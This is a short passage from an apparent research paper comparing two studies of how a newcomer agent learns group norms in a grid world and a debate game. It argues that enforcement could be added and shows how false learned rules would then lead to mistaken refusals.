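Normative competence, as Hadfield and colleagues define it, also covers how an agent sanctions others, but neither study lets the newcomer sanction anyone. In the grid world, the newcomer can only move or wait, and the program assigns the red X's. In the debate, only the members decide whom to answer. The closest either study comes to enforcement is judging another agent's planned move, which Li and colleagues use as a training exercise.

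The debate could easily include enforcement. Once the newcomer had settled in, a second could arrive, and the first would have to decide whether to answer it. False rules would then matter more than they do now. A newcomer that wrongly believes messages need stars, "side" and "velmish" still gets its own messages through as long as it includes the lightning bolt. As an enforcer, it would refuse to answer a second newcomer that had followed the group's only real rule, and the second newcomer could not know that the refusal was a mistake.
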